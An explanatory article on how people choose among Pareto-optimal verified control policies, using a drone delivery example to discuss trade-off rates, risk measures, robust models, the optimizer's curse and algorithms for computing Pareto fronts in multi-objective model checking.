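# Human selection among Pareto-optimal verified policies

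## The choice and the terms needed to describe it

Designers of autonomous systems usually have several goals that a machine cannot fully meet at once. For instance, they may want a delivery drone to be fast and not to crash. Software can take a mathematical model of such a system, compute many ways of controlling it, prove how well each one meets every goal, and discard any that another beats on all of them. Several usually remain, and human selection among Pareto-optimal verified policies is the step in which a person picks one.

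*Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?* (Miettinen and Hakanen, 2017) traces the theory that a problem can have many optimal solutions back to Francis Edgeworth (1881), Vilfredo Pareto (1896 and 1906) and Tjalling Koopmans (1951). *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) brought it to model checking, the branch of computer science that proves properties of a system from a model of it. One of its examples is a server with two clients, where raising the chance that the first client gets a reply may lower the second client's chance.

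### Five policies for one drone

Suppose a company delivers parcels by drone, and its software offers five ways of flying the same trip.

| Policy | Expected time (minutes) | Probability of losing the drone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.050 |
| B | 26 | 0.020 |
| C | 40 | 0.010 |
| D | 30 | 0.030 |
| E | 34 | 0.016 |

These figures are computed from a model, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the known probabilities that each action will lead to particular next states. For the drone, a state might record position, battery charge and wind. The probabilities account for actions that do not go as intended. In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen and Parker, 2021), a rescue robot that tries to drive down a road moves with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1 because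 its sensors are noisy.

An MDP leaves open which action the machine takes. A policy is a rule that determines the action in each situation. (Policies are also called strategies, controllers or, in verification, adversaries.) The drone in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) delivers packages among buildings. Its policy is to cross between rooftops only when it can do so without a collision, and otherwise to loiter at the roof. A policy that waited less would presumably save time and run more risk, the same kind of difference as between A and C.

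An objective is a quantity that somebody wants large or small. The company has two objectives, expected time and the probability of loss, and wants both small. Both are averages over many flights, so a particular flight under policy B may take more or less than the expected 26 minutes.

Verification establishes a policy's numbers. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish two questions about an MDP. The more common one is whether a bound holds under every possible policy, for example whether the probability of losing a message packet stays below 0.05 whatever the controller does. The other, often called controller synthesis, is whether some policy meets the bound. The company's list concerns the second question. In both cases the tool computes a maximum or a minimum over all policies, and the two can differ enough to matter in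 practice. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) models a drone that must find three objects and drop them off within 900 seconds. The model has about 116 million states, and the probability of completing the mission lies between 0.6787 and 0.7610, depending on how one resolves the choices the model leaves open.

Such results hold only within the model. *Dynamic Certification* certifies that its delivery drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time, but one of the model's parameters is the probability that a grounded drone regains its lost connection. If the real radio link is worse than the modeled one, the drone will succeed less often than it does in the model, even though the proof is still valid.

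B takes 26 minutes and loses the drone in 2% of flights, while D takes 30 minutes and loses it in 3%. Anyone who cares only about time and losses has no reason to choose D. B dominates D, which means it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

No argument of this kind can rank A, B, C and E against one another, because every switch between them gains on one objective and loses on the other. Miettinen and Hakanen call such options "mathematically incomparable". *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that with one objective, any policy is better than, worse than or equal to any other, whereas several objectives give only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of policies unranked.

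The Pareto front is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. A, B and C belong to it. E belongs to it only if the company insists on fixed policies, since a policy that picks between B and C at random can beat E on both objectives.

Being on the Pareto front is a weaker recommendation than the word "optimal" suggests. A loses one drone in twenty, but it is on the front because nothing else is as fast. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an academic wants much recognition for little effort. The three corners of the front are resubmitting a paper to a conference until it is accepted, putting it on a public archive, and not writing it. Chen and Parker's rescue robot has three fixed routes on its front, which trade the length of the drive against the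 number of fire zones it passes. The map contains every road and every fire, but it doesn't determine how many extra blocks are worth driving to avoid a fire zone.

### The exchange rate behind a choice

For the drone, the missing number is a rate between minutes and lost drones. One can work out what each step along the front costs. Over 1,000 flights, A loses 50 drones on average and B loses 20. B also takes 6 minutes longer per flight, or 6,000 minutes in all, so each loss averted costs 200 minutes:

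(26 − 20) / (0.050 − 0.020) = 6 / 0.030 = 200

The step from B to C is much dearer. It averts 10 more losses per 1,000 flights and takes 14,000 more minutes:

(40 − 26) / (0.020 − 0.010) = 14 / 0.010 = 1,400

Miettinen and Hakanen define a trade-off in just this way, as the ratio between the change in one objective and the change in another.

If the chooser always values avoiding one loss at *r* minutes, the best policy is the one that minimizes time + *r* × probability of loss. B beats A when 26 + 0.020*r* < 20 + 0.050*r*, which means *r* is above 200. B beats C when 26 + 0.020*r* < 40 + 0.010*r*, which means *r* is below 1,400. So a person who chooses B acts as if avoiding the loss of a drone were worth between 200 and 1,400 minutes, or between about three hours and about a day. Choosing A implies that *r* is at most 200, and choosing C implies that it is at least 1,400.

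That interval is wide enough that two people could disagree sevenfold about the worth of a drone and still both choose B, without learning from the choice that they disagree.

The interval from 200 to 1,400 for the implied rate follows from the option chosen and its neighbours. It is evidence about the chooser's values only if the chooser was in fact trading one objective for the other. A manager might instead have a rule that no policy may lose more than 2.5% of drones, and take the fastest one that complies. This rule also selects B, although the manager never weighed a minute against a loss. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) holds that every selection applies some function that turns the objectives into a single value, even if its use is "implicit and hidden" in the user's thinking. However, the survey states this as a premise,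 and the function need not be a constant rate.

Economists use the same inference on public decisions that put lives at risk. In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 miles per hour. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2002) estimates that the higher limit raised speeds by about 3.5% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. In the 21 states that adopted it and had complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, that comes to $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars. Because the states accepted this tradeoff, the figure is an upper bound on the value they implicitly placed on a life (a state that valued lives more highly would have kept the old limit). The estimate has no lower bound, whereas B has one because A was also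 available. The inference also makes the strong assumption that legislators had some idea of how many deaths to expect.

A rate can also be public from the start. The US Department of Transportation publishes the value of a statistical life that its analyses should use, which is $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. People can dispute that number without first having to reconstruct it from past decisions. Once a rate is fixed, nobody has to choose from a list of policies. If the drone company prices a lost drone at $6,000 and a minute of delay at $10, then *r* is 600. Policies A, B and C score 50, 38 and 46, so B is selected because it has the lowest score.

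### Before, during or after the computation

The company could therefore settle its preference before computing anything, after seeing the list, or while the computation runs, by going back and forth with the software. It may express its preference as weights, limits or comparisons between options, and the timing matters separately from the form.

Stating preferences first has advantages. The software needs to find only one policy, and whoever has the authority to set the rate can do so once, openly, for every drone in the fleet. But people must then state preferences about outcomes they have not seen. Miettinen and Hakanen warn that people's hopes may be too high or too low, so that the result disappoints them. Weights are especially risky. Miettinen and Hakanen cite a textbook problem about choosing a spouse from three candidates on five criteria, in which the weighted sum selects the candidate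 who is worst on the criterion with the largest weight.

The drone shows a simpler version of the difficulty. An engineer who raises *r* from 190 to 210 switches the fleet from A to B and cuts losses by more than half, but raising it further, to 1,390, changes nothing. Nobody could predict this from the weights alone, and in practice engineers tend to adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this is a half-blind search, which may stop far from the best available policy. They compare two studies of the same industrial clutch, which had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining them and found some policies that were better than those in the first. They also object that guessing the weights puts decision power "where it does not belong: with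 the engineers", when a government, for example, should make the trade-off in a water reservoir.

Choosing afterwards answers both complaints. The chooser sees what is possible, and the engineers can hand over a list without having made the choice themselves. According to Roijers and colleagues, weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, so decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences. Some losses are also hard to price. Their example is a new train line that makes a transport system more efficient but blocks a beautiful view. A council can vote on the line without agreeing on what the view is worth.

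Looking at finished options can even show that the objectives were wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller that treats pollution across part of a city as a single quantity. The designers see from a map of the results that levels are high around a school, so they split the objective in two, one for the area as a whole and one for sensitive places. Changing the weight on the original objective could not have separated the two. If the chooser's preferences change later, they can switch to another policy already on the list.

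Software may spend hours computing parts of the Pareto front that nobody wants, and comparing the options takes the chooser's attention. With two objectives, the chooser can see the whole front on a two-dimensional plot. Miettinen and Hakanen point out that no equally natural plot exists for three or more objectives, and that a long list of options is hard to analyse. A person can easily compare five drone policies but would struggle with five hundred that have six objectives.

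Interactive methods try to avoid both problems. The software shows one or a few options, the person says what should improve and what may get worse, and the software uses that answer to compute the next options. The person can start without a complete set of preferences, correct earlier answers, and learn what the system can do during the process. However, the sequence of options can influence the final choice. Miettinen and Hakanen note that people sometimes anchor near the first solution they see, or refuse to give up anything they already have, and so never reach the option they would like best.

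In the newest systems, this exchange takes place in ordinary language. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, describes one such system at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Users type what they want, a language model translates the request into settings for the optimiser, and the optimiser returns a solution for them to accept, reject or refine. Ceyhan tried it on past cases of assigning orders to couriers. Users could explore extremes and compromises by referring back to earlier solutions, but the trial also exposed translation errors, where the settings did not match the request and the optimiser, though working correctly, solved the wrong problem. Ceyhan's remedy is to let users see and correct the settings, which brings back some of the technical detail that the chat was supposed to spare them.

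The timing of the choice thus largely determines whose judgement counts. A regulator, a manager or, by default, an engineer sets the rate if it is fixed in advance, while whoever is at the screen chooses from a finished list. In both cases, the mathematics removes D and any policy like it, but it cannot rank A, B and C because the model does not specify how many minutes a drone is worth.

A dispatcher's choice may add information that the model lacks, for instance that today's parcel is blood for a hospital, so minutes matter more than usual. Or the dispatcher may have no such information and choose B because it looks like a sensible middle, and the company's records would show B in both cases.

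## Setting the objectives and the model

The dispatcher who picks B is choosing from a table that other people designed. They defined risk as the probability of losing a drone on a flight, limited the columns to time and losses, and judged certain figures for wind and battery life accurate enough to use. A different decision on any of these could have given the dispatcher other policies to choose from, or made another one look best.

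### Measures of risk

The simplest measure is expected harm, the average over all flights. It treats a sure loss of $60 and a 1% chance of losing $6,000 as equal. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that this is an adequate measure of safety, and ask whether a passenger would be happy with a self-driving car that does not crash on average. The opposite extreme is to judge a policy by its worst possible outcome, but a car held to that standard could not drive at all, because any trip could end in a crash.

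The probability that some harm occurs, often within a time limit, lies between the two. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties*, a manual page for a model-checking program, lists time-limited probabilities among the objectives the program accepts. The limit matters because a policy that keeps the drone loitering until its battery is low can have a small probability of loss in the first 20 minutes and a large one over the whole trip.

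A percentile of harm, also called value at risk (VaR), is the smallest amount that no more than a given share of flights exceed. If the 97th percentile is $1,000, at most 3% of flights cause more than $1,000 of harm. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm over the worst 3% of flights.

These measures can rank two policies differently. Suppose a low route through trees damages the drone on 4% of flights, at $1,000 per repair, while a high route in strong wind destroys it on 1% of flights, at $6,000 per loss.

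| Measure | Low route | High route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $40 | $60 | Low |
| Probability of any harm | 4% | 1% | High |
| 97th percentile (VaR) | $1,000 | $0 | High |
| Average of the worst 3% (CVaR) | $1,000 | $2,000 | Low |

On the high route, the worst 3% of flights consist of the 1% that crash and 2% in which nothing happens, so CVaR is 0.01 × 6,000 / 0.03 = $2,000. The percentile is zero because fewer than 3% of flights crash. Expected harm and CVaR can also rank the routes differently. If the high route lost only one drone in 200, its expected harm would fall to $30, below the low route's $40, but its worst 1% of flights would still cost $3,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for the low route.

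When every loss is equally bad, as in the company's original table, the probability of a loss is enough, and Majumdar and Pavone accept probability limits for yes-or-no events such as collisions. Percentiles are hard to defend when severity varies. In one of their examples, one controller's loss never exceeds 3, while another has a 20% chance of losing ten billion. The loss that at most 30% of outcomes exceed is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so this percentile favours the second. In 2014, banking regulators on the Basel Committee changed their market-risk guidelines to replace VaR, which is a percentile, with CVaR.

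CVaR has a drawback too, because it needs all harms on one scale. Majumdar and Pavone assume that every cost, including time, fuel, crashes and wear, is expressed in money. Whoever builds such a scale sets the exchange rates between those harms before the person choosing a policy sees any options.

Using CVaR also complicates the computation. If the company flips a coin between the low and the high route, its expected harm is $50, midway between the two, but its CVaR is about $1,667, worse than the midpoint of $1,500. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, show that software can handle CVaR efficiently for a single payoff, but that limiting the CVaR of several payoffs at once makes the problem NP-hard, so nobody has a fast general method for it. For a total that accumulates along the way, *Positivity-hardness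 results on Markov decision processes* (2023) proves that checking a CVaR bound is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, a notoriously difficult question about whether certain number sequences ever turn negative. Designers may settle for expected values and probabilities because their tools can compute them, even where CVaR would describe the danger better.

### Limits and objectives to trade

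Having chosen a measure, the company must decide whether to cap the risk or leave it open to trade. PRISM offers a query for each approach. A "numerical" query puts a limit on one objective and optimises the other, while a "Pareto" query leaves both open and returns the front. (An "achievability" query puts limits on everything and asks whether any policy meets them all.)

With a 2.5% limit on losses, B is the best fixed policy, but a randomised policy can be slightly faster. Flying A on one sixth of trips and B on the rest takes 25 minutes on average, one less than B, and loses exactly 2.5% of drones. The optimum uses the whole allowance because reducing losses below the limit earns no credit. A dispatcher who sees only the selected policy cannot tell that tightening the limit from 2% to 1% would add 14 minutes to every flight.

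Lexicographic ordering is stricter because a lower-ranked objective matters only when policies tie on every objective ranked above it. The company must fly A if time ranks first and C if safety does. With safety first, it would have to fly C even if the trip took ten hours, because no time saved could justify even the smallest increase in risk.

Few people hold either view, so designers often add a threshold. *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, 2021) suggests that an agent should first bring the probability of an adverse event below an acceptable level and only then pursue its other objectives. Similarly, D'Argenio and colleagues describe the tool Uppaal Stratego as first finding everything the hard constraints permit and then optimising a single "soft" quantity within that set. Such a threshold makes sense where a law or a physical fact sets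 the limit, or where a company does not want each dispatcher to trade safety against other objectives.

A limit on an average can allow unacceptable individual outcomes. An expected delivery time of at most 30 minutes allows a policy that takes 10 minutes on half of its trips and 50 on the rest. If the parcel is blood that spoils after 40 minutes, half of the deliveries fail. When the safety of a single decision matters most, as in choosing a medical treatment, Mannion and colleagues recommend scoring each run and then averaging the scores.

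### Proxies and omissions

In Chen and Parker's rescue example, risk is the number of fire zones that the robot passes. A huge fire counts the same as a small one, and the count does not indicate how likely the robot is to burn. This is fine for illustrating an algorithm, but it limits what we can learn from a person's choice. Suppose a person picks a point on the front where the robot drives three extra blocks to avoid one zone. That choice could mean accepting 30 extra blocks per robot saved, if a zone destroys one robot in ten, or 3,000, if it destroys one in a thousand.

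If a harm has no objective, not even a proxy, it cannot appear on the front. Dominance compares policies only on the listed objectives, so two policies with equal times and losses count as the same result however much they differ otherwise. The software can also delete the policy that does best on the missing harm. Suppose D follows a river and passes over 10 homes, while the other four routes each pass over 400. B dominates D on time and losses, so if those are the only objectives, the software deletes D and no weighting of minutes against drones can restore it. If noise were a third objective, none of the other four routes would dominate D.

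People leave out objectives more often than they expect. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), participants in three studies listed their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. They omitted nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and rated the omitted ones almost as important as those they had listed. A case study of strategic planning at a high-tech firm gave similar results. A follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), found that people produced more objectives, without a loss of quality, when they received category names, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Showing them sample objectives helped less.

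If a designer adds every objective that anyone mentions, almost every policy may end up on the Pareto front, because each added objective makes it harder for one policy to dominate another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which offers eight checks for the reward functions that train self-driving cars, also treats two attributes that measure the same outcome as a warning sign. A weighted sum would count that outcome twice.

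### Uncertain probabilities

Even with a complete set of objectives, their values depend on the model's probabilities, which usually come from limited data. Suppose the company's engineers calculate the losses under the least favourable wind and equipment conditions consistent with the evidence. Each policy's score is again its time plus 600 minutes per loss, and the lowest score is best.

| Policy | Time (minutes) | Nominal loss | Score | Worst-case loss | Score |
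|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.050 | 50 | 0.070 | 62 |
| B | 26 | 0.020 | 38 | 0.045 | 53 |
| C | 40 | 0.010 | 46 | 0.012 | 47.2 |

The chooser picks B on the nominal figures and C on the worst-case figures, even though their values stay the same. The worst-case figures narrow the range of rates that favour B from 200–1,400 minutes per loss to about 240–424.

Engineers can build such ranges into the model. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines a robust MDP as one that gives each action in each state a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single one. The usual aim is to find a policy that performs best under the least favourable of these distributions. In an interval MDP, ranges of probabilities define the sets. For example, the model might give a range of 0.85 to 0.95 for the probability that a robot moves when told to, instead of a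 single value of 0.9.

*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to several objectives. At each step, the policy picks an action, an imagined opponent called "nature" picks probabilities from within the ranges, and chance determines the next state. A policy achieves a set of target values only if it meets all of them whatever nature picks.

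One of their examples is a single decision between two actions. Action *a* earns a reward of 3 and reaches a target with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Action *b* earns 1 and reaches the target with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5. At the midpoints, both actions succeed half of the time and *a* earns more, so *a* dominates *b*. But in the worst case *a* succeeds with probability 1/3 and *b* with probability 2/5, so both are on the front. The drone company's D could return to the front in the same way, since B would no longer dominate it if D's worst-case loss probability were 0.035.

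Robust fronts are hard to compute. Hahn and colleagues proved that finding a policy that meets several robust targets is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Their algorithm approximates the front, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model, but their case studies took only seconds on a laptop. In one, a robot had to cross a map with obstacles. They divided the map into 204 cells, and the ranges arose because the robot could be anywhere within a cell. They picked three points on the front, with at least a 95%, 90% or 66% chance of arriving safely and an expected distance of at most 50, 45 or 25, respectively. In 500 simulated runs of each policy, the results agreed with the guarantees. The safest policy took a long detour through open space, and the riskiest went through a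 narrow passage.

A worst-case figure can be too pessimistic. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that efficient algorithms rely on rectangularity, roughly the assumption that the uncertainty in one state is independent of the uncertainty in another. For the drone, this assumption would let the wind blow from the most harmful direction at every rooftop. The worst cases for different policies may also come from different conditions, such as strong wind for A and a weak battery for C, so the company may be comparing results that could never occur on the same day. A company that applies CVaR to worst-case probabilities is also being cautious twice because, as Majumdar and Pavone note, CVaR is itself equivalent to a worst-case average over a set of probability distributions.

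### The optimizer's curse

Ranges help with errors that somebody anticipated, but selecting the option with the best estimate introduces another error. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that even if estimates are right on average, that option tends to turn out worse than estimated, because an option is more likely to be selected if its error is favorable. In their illustration, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it would average about 2.04.

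Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, rather than 0.22, when the true values are 1 apart, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

Verification does not remove this problem. Software that searches a vast number of policies for the lowest probability of loss will favour actions whose risk the model understates, so the drone will crash more often than the table indicates.

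In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from data-driven policies. All but two used a predictive model to estimate the gains. To test how misleading this could be, they simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published work on real refugees. One of the teams behind that work has since shown real gains using a method without a predictive model, so the simulation casts doubt on the usual method more than on the programme. Bastani and colleagues also prove that picking a policy with one model and evaluating it with another does not reliably solve the problem.

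Simulation noise is easier to control. If software estimates 100 policies by simulation and gives each a 95% confidence interval, at least one interval will almost certainly miss the true value. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore use stricter intervals, so that all of them contain their true values with the stated probability. These intervals don't account for errors in the model's probabilities.

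Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards its prior expectation, most strongly where data are thin. Suppose policy X lost 1 drone in 100 test flights and policy Y lost 30 in 2,000. The raw rates are 1% and 1.5%, so X looks safer. If experience with similar policies counts as another 100 flights with 3 losses, the adjusted rates are 4/200, or 2%, for X and 33/2,100, or about 1.6%, for Y, so Y now looks safer. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes picking the best option from accurately estimating how the chosen option will perform, and a company that has to budget for replacement drones needs to do both.

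### Signs of trouble

Some faults can be detected before any drone flies. *Reward (Mis)design* recommends finding outcomes that the objective scores equally and checking whether people would also consider them equal. At 600 minutes per loss, losing a drone counts the same as delaying deliveries by ten hours in total. If a manager finds that absurd, the rate is wrong. The paper also treats trial-and-error tuning as a warning sign. If engineers redefined "risk" several times until the front looked reasonable, they have already made part of the choice. It is also a bad sign if nobody can translate a unit of risk into something that happens to a drone or a person, or if the preferred policy changes whenever a probability shifts slightly within its plausible range.

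Other faults show up only in use. According to the table, B will lose about 20 drones in 1,000 flights. Chance alone would rarely raise the losses to 35, so losing that many would suggest that the model was wrong or that B got its place through an error in its favor. Dispatchers' requests are also evidence. If dispatchers who know the area keep asking for D, the company should find out what D does better before assuming they misread the table.

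## Computing the Pareto front and the policies behind it

Once the company has settled its objectives and its model, software has to find the policies for the table. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen et al., 2019) reports that the number of policies in its test models often has more than 10,000 digits, even counting only policies that use neither chance nor memory. The software therefore needs a way to find the best policies without examining the rest, and some proof that it has missed none of them.

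### Three queries and a convex set

The Pareto query is the most informative of PRISM's three queries. Once the software has computed the front, a user can read from it the answer to an achievability query or a numerical query, such as finding the shortest expected time with losses of at most 1.5%. Forejt and colleagues note that this needs no further model checking.

A single policy must meet all the bounds in an achievability query. Policy A takes less than 25 minutes and policy C loses fewer than 1.5% of drones, so both checks would succeed if run separately, but no policy in the company's model meets both bounds.

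A result is achievable if some policy does at least that well on every objective. In an MDP, the set of achievable results is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable results is achievable too. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, give the reason in a sentence: play one policy with probability *c* and the other with probability 1 − *c*. If the drone flies B with probability *c* and C otherwise, its averages are

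time = 26*c* + 40(1 − *c*)

loss = 0.020*c* + 0.010(1 − *c*)

and as *c* runs from 0 to 1, the result moves along the line from C to B.

Berthon and colleagues give the example of a game show with a bike and a surfboard as prizes. One way of playing always wins the bike and wins the board a third of the time, and another does the reverse. A contestant who tosses a fair coin to choose between them wins each prize with probability 2/3. In this game the contestant can get the same odds without the coin by rolling a particular die, but no fixed policy reaches most points on the line between two policies' odds.

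Convexity depends on the objectives being averages or probabilities. It fails for CVaR, which is why the coin flip between the low and high routes was worse than the midpoint. For the probability of reaching a goal and for expected totals such as time, the achievable set has finitely many corners, each produced by a policy that makes no random choices. For another kind of payoff, *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) constructs an MDP in which infinitely many fixed policies each produce a different corner, so no software could list them all.

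### A linear program over expected visits

Etessami and colleagues search for policies with a linear program, which optimises a weighted sum of unknowns under constraints on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times the drone takes each action in each state.

For example, in a model with one decision, the drone stands on a windy roof. It can cross at once, which takes 20 minutes and has a 5% chance of losing the drone, or it can wait 10 minutes, during which the wind drops with probability 1/2. Crossing in calm air also takes 20 minutes but has only a 1% chance of losing the drone. A policy that always crosses at once has A's figures, 20 minutes and 5%. A policy that always waits for calm air needs two waits on average, so it has C's figures, 40 minutes and 1%.

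Let *x* be the expected number of crossings in wind, *w* the expected number of waits and *z* the expected number of crossings in calm air. The drone starts on the windy roof once and finds itself there again after half of its waits. Each time, it either crosses or waits, so the visits must balance:

*x* + *w* = 1 + 0.5*w*

It reaches calm air after the other half of its waits, so *z* = 0.5*w*. Both objectives are sums of the same unknowns:

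time = 20*x* + 10*w* + 20*z*

loss = 0.05*x* + 0.01*z*

The numbers *x* = 0.5, *w* = 1 and *z* = 0.5 satisfy both balance equations and give 30 minutes and 3% losses. Dividing each action's count by the total for its state turns these numbers back into a policy. On the windy roof, the drone should cross with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and otherwise wait.

Etessami and colleagues proved that when each objective is to reach a set of end states, the linear program has a solution if any policy achieves the required probabilities, however complicated its use of memory. A policy that depends only on the current state can then achieve them too, though it may need to randomise. The software must first remove states from which no end state is reachable, because a drone could circle in them forever and make the expected counts infinite. Richer requirements, such as "every request eventually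 receives a response", can require memory as well as randomisation. The software then adds the memory to the model and solves the same kind of program on the larger model. Later researchers extended the method to expected totals such as time.

Deciding whether one combination of targets is achievable takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, so large models are feasible in practice. Listing the whole front can take much longer. Etessami and colleagues construct models with *n* states and only two objectives whose fronts have at least about *n*^(log *n*) corners, which grows faster than any polynomial. They therefore compute an approximate front. When the objectives are probabilities to be maximized, every achievable result exceeds some listed result by at most a factor of 1 + ε on each objective. The computation time is polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε, so making the list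 ten times as precise does not make the computation prohibitively longer.

### Finding the corners with weights

Linear programs with one unknown for every action in every state soon exhaust memory, and they are poorly suited to time limits such as "within 20 minutes". In 2012, Forejt and colleagues replaced the single large program with a series of easier problems. Each problem minimises one weighted sum of the objectives, and its solution determines the weights for the next.

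In each round, the software uses value iteration. It first gives every state a provisional score, such as zero. It then recalculates each state's score by adding each available action's immediate cost to the average score of the states that may follow, and keeping the lowest total. Each repetition carries information about later losses one step back towards the start of the trip. When no score changes by more than a small threshold, the software records the best action in each state. These actions form a policy, and the software calculates its time and loss separately to get one point on the front.

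The search takes five rounds for the company's model. The software receives only the best score in each round, but the table lists the scores of all five policies for comparison.

| Quantity minimised | A | B | C | D | E | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 | 26 | 40 | 30 | 34 | A |
| Loss | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.016 | C |
| Time + 500 × loss | 45 | 36 | 45 | 45 | 42 | B |
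| Time + 200 × loss | 30 | 30 | 42 | 36 | 37.2 | A and B |
| Time + 1,400 × loss | 90 | 54 | 54 | 72 | 56.4 | B and C |

Minimising time alone finds A, and minimising loss alone finds C. C takes 20 minutes longer than A and lowers the probability of loss by 0.04, so the line from A to C has a rate of 20 / 0.04, or 500 minutes per loss. At that rate, A and C both score 45. The software then searches for a policy with a lower score and finds B, which scores 36.

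This round also shows that no policy in the model, randomised or not, can score less than 36. But a policy that takes 31 minutes and loses 1% of drones would score exactly 36, so it could still exist, and it would make C pointless. The software therefore tests the two new lines. The rate is 200 from A to B and, as before, 1,400 from B to C. Neither round finds a new policy. At the rate of 1,400 the minimum is 54, and the 31-minute policy would score 45, so it cannot exist. The achievable results and those ruled out now meet along the lines A–B and B–C, so the front is complete.

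The Pareto front of a large model can have many short edges, so Forejt and colleagues stop when the gap between the two regions is smaller than a chosen tolerance. The number of rounds can grow exponentially in the worst case, but their two-objective examples needed at most 11 points. On a desktop computer of the time, their method took 0.87 seconds on a consensus protocol model with 61,017 states, while linear programming took 144 seconds. Computing the complete front for the largest model, a scheduler with about 2.5 million states, took an hour and a half. Linear programming ran out of memory on much smaller models.

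Extra objectives make the Pareto front slower to compute. For a protocol that forms teams of agents, with about 908,000 states, Forejt and colleagues needed 6 points and 13 seconds with two objectives, but 57 points and 142 seconds with three. More recent software also slows down. In tests that D'Argenio and colleagues published in 2025, the model checker Storm ran for an hour without finishing a model with only 317 states, because the model had six objectives.

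### What a randomised policy offers the chooser

E is not the best policy at any rate, including those not in the table. It beats B only if 34 + 0.016*r* is less than 26 + 0.020*r*, so *r* must be above 2,000. It beats C only if 34 + 0.016*r* is less than 40 + 0.010*r*, so *r* must be below 1,000. No rate satisfies both conditions. No fixed policy dominates E, but an even coin toss between B and C does, averaging 33 minutes and a 1.5% loss against E's 34 minutes and 1.6%.

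The same coin toss answers the numerical query about losses of at most 1.5%. It averages 33 minutes, while C, the fastest fixed policy that meets the limit, averages 40. Half of the flights average 26 minutes with a 2% risk of loss, and the other half average 40 minutes with a 1% risk. Someone who sees only "33 minutes, 1.5%" in a table might wrongly imagine that the drone is moderately careful on every flight.

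The chooser also has to know when the coin is tossed. In the policies Forejt and colleagues build, the system makes a single random choice at the start and then follows one fixed policy. If the company tosses a coin before each flight, it should lose about 15 drones in 1,000 flights. If an engineer instead tosses it once and installs the resulting policy on the whole fleet, the expected loss is still 1.5%, but the company will lose either about 20 drones or about 10, with a 50% chance of exceeding its limit for as long as the software stays in place.

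Even a toss before every flight may not satisfy the purpose of the limit. Each flight has a 1.5% risk before the toss, but afterwards the company knows whether the risk is 2% or 1%. An insurer who cares about the annual total can accept that, but a regulator who meant that no drone should take off with a risk above 1.5% cannot, because half of the flights would break the rule.

Random choices during the flight can also create differences between policies that the averages don't show. In the model with one windy roof, the linear program produced a policy under which the drone crosses with probability 1/3 whenever it is windy. Tossing a coin at the start between "cross at once" and "wait for calm air" gives the same averages of 30 minutes and 3% losses. But in one flight in six under the first policy, the drone waits at least ten minutes and then crosses in the wind anyway, so the wait doesn't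 make the crossing any safer. This never happens under the second policy. A chooser who would object to the first policy therefore needs to see more than the averages.

Some combinations of goals require a randomized policy. Etessami and colleagues describe a small system with two goals, either of which a controller could reach with certainty if it ignored the other. Every policy without randomness makes one of the goals impossible, but a policy that tosses a coin at the right moment, and records that it has done so, gives each goal a positive probability.

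### The price of simpler policies

Companies often have good reasons to refuse randomised policies. Delgrange and colleagues point out that randomisation makes behaviour hard to reproduce, which complicates debugging, that people often dislike it in medicine, and that a manufacturer wants all copies of a product to have the same design. Policies that need memory can also be a problem, since a small device may have little of it.

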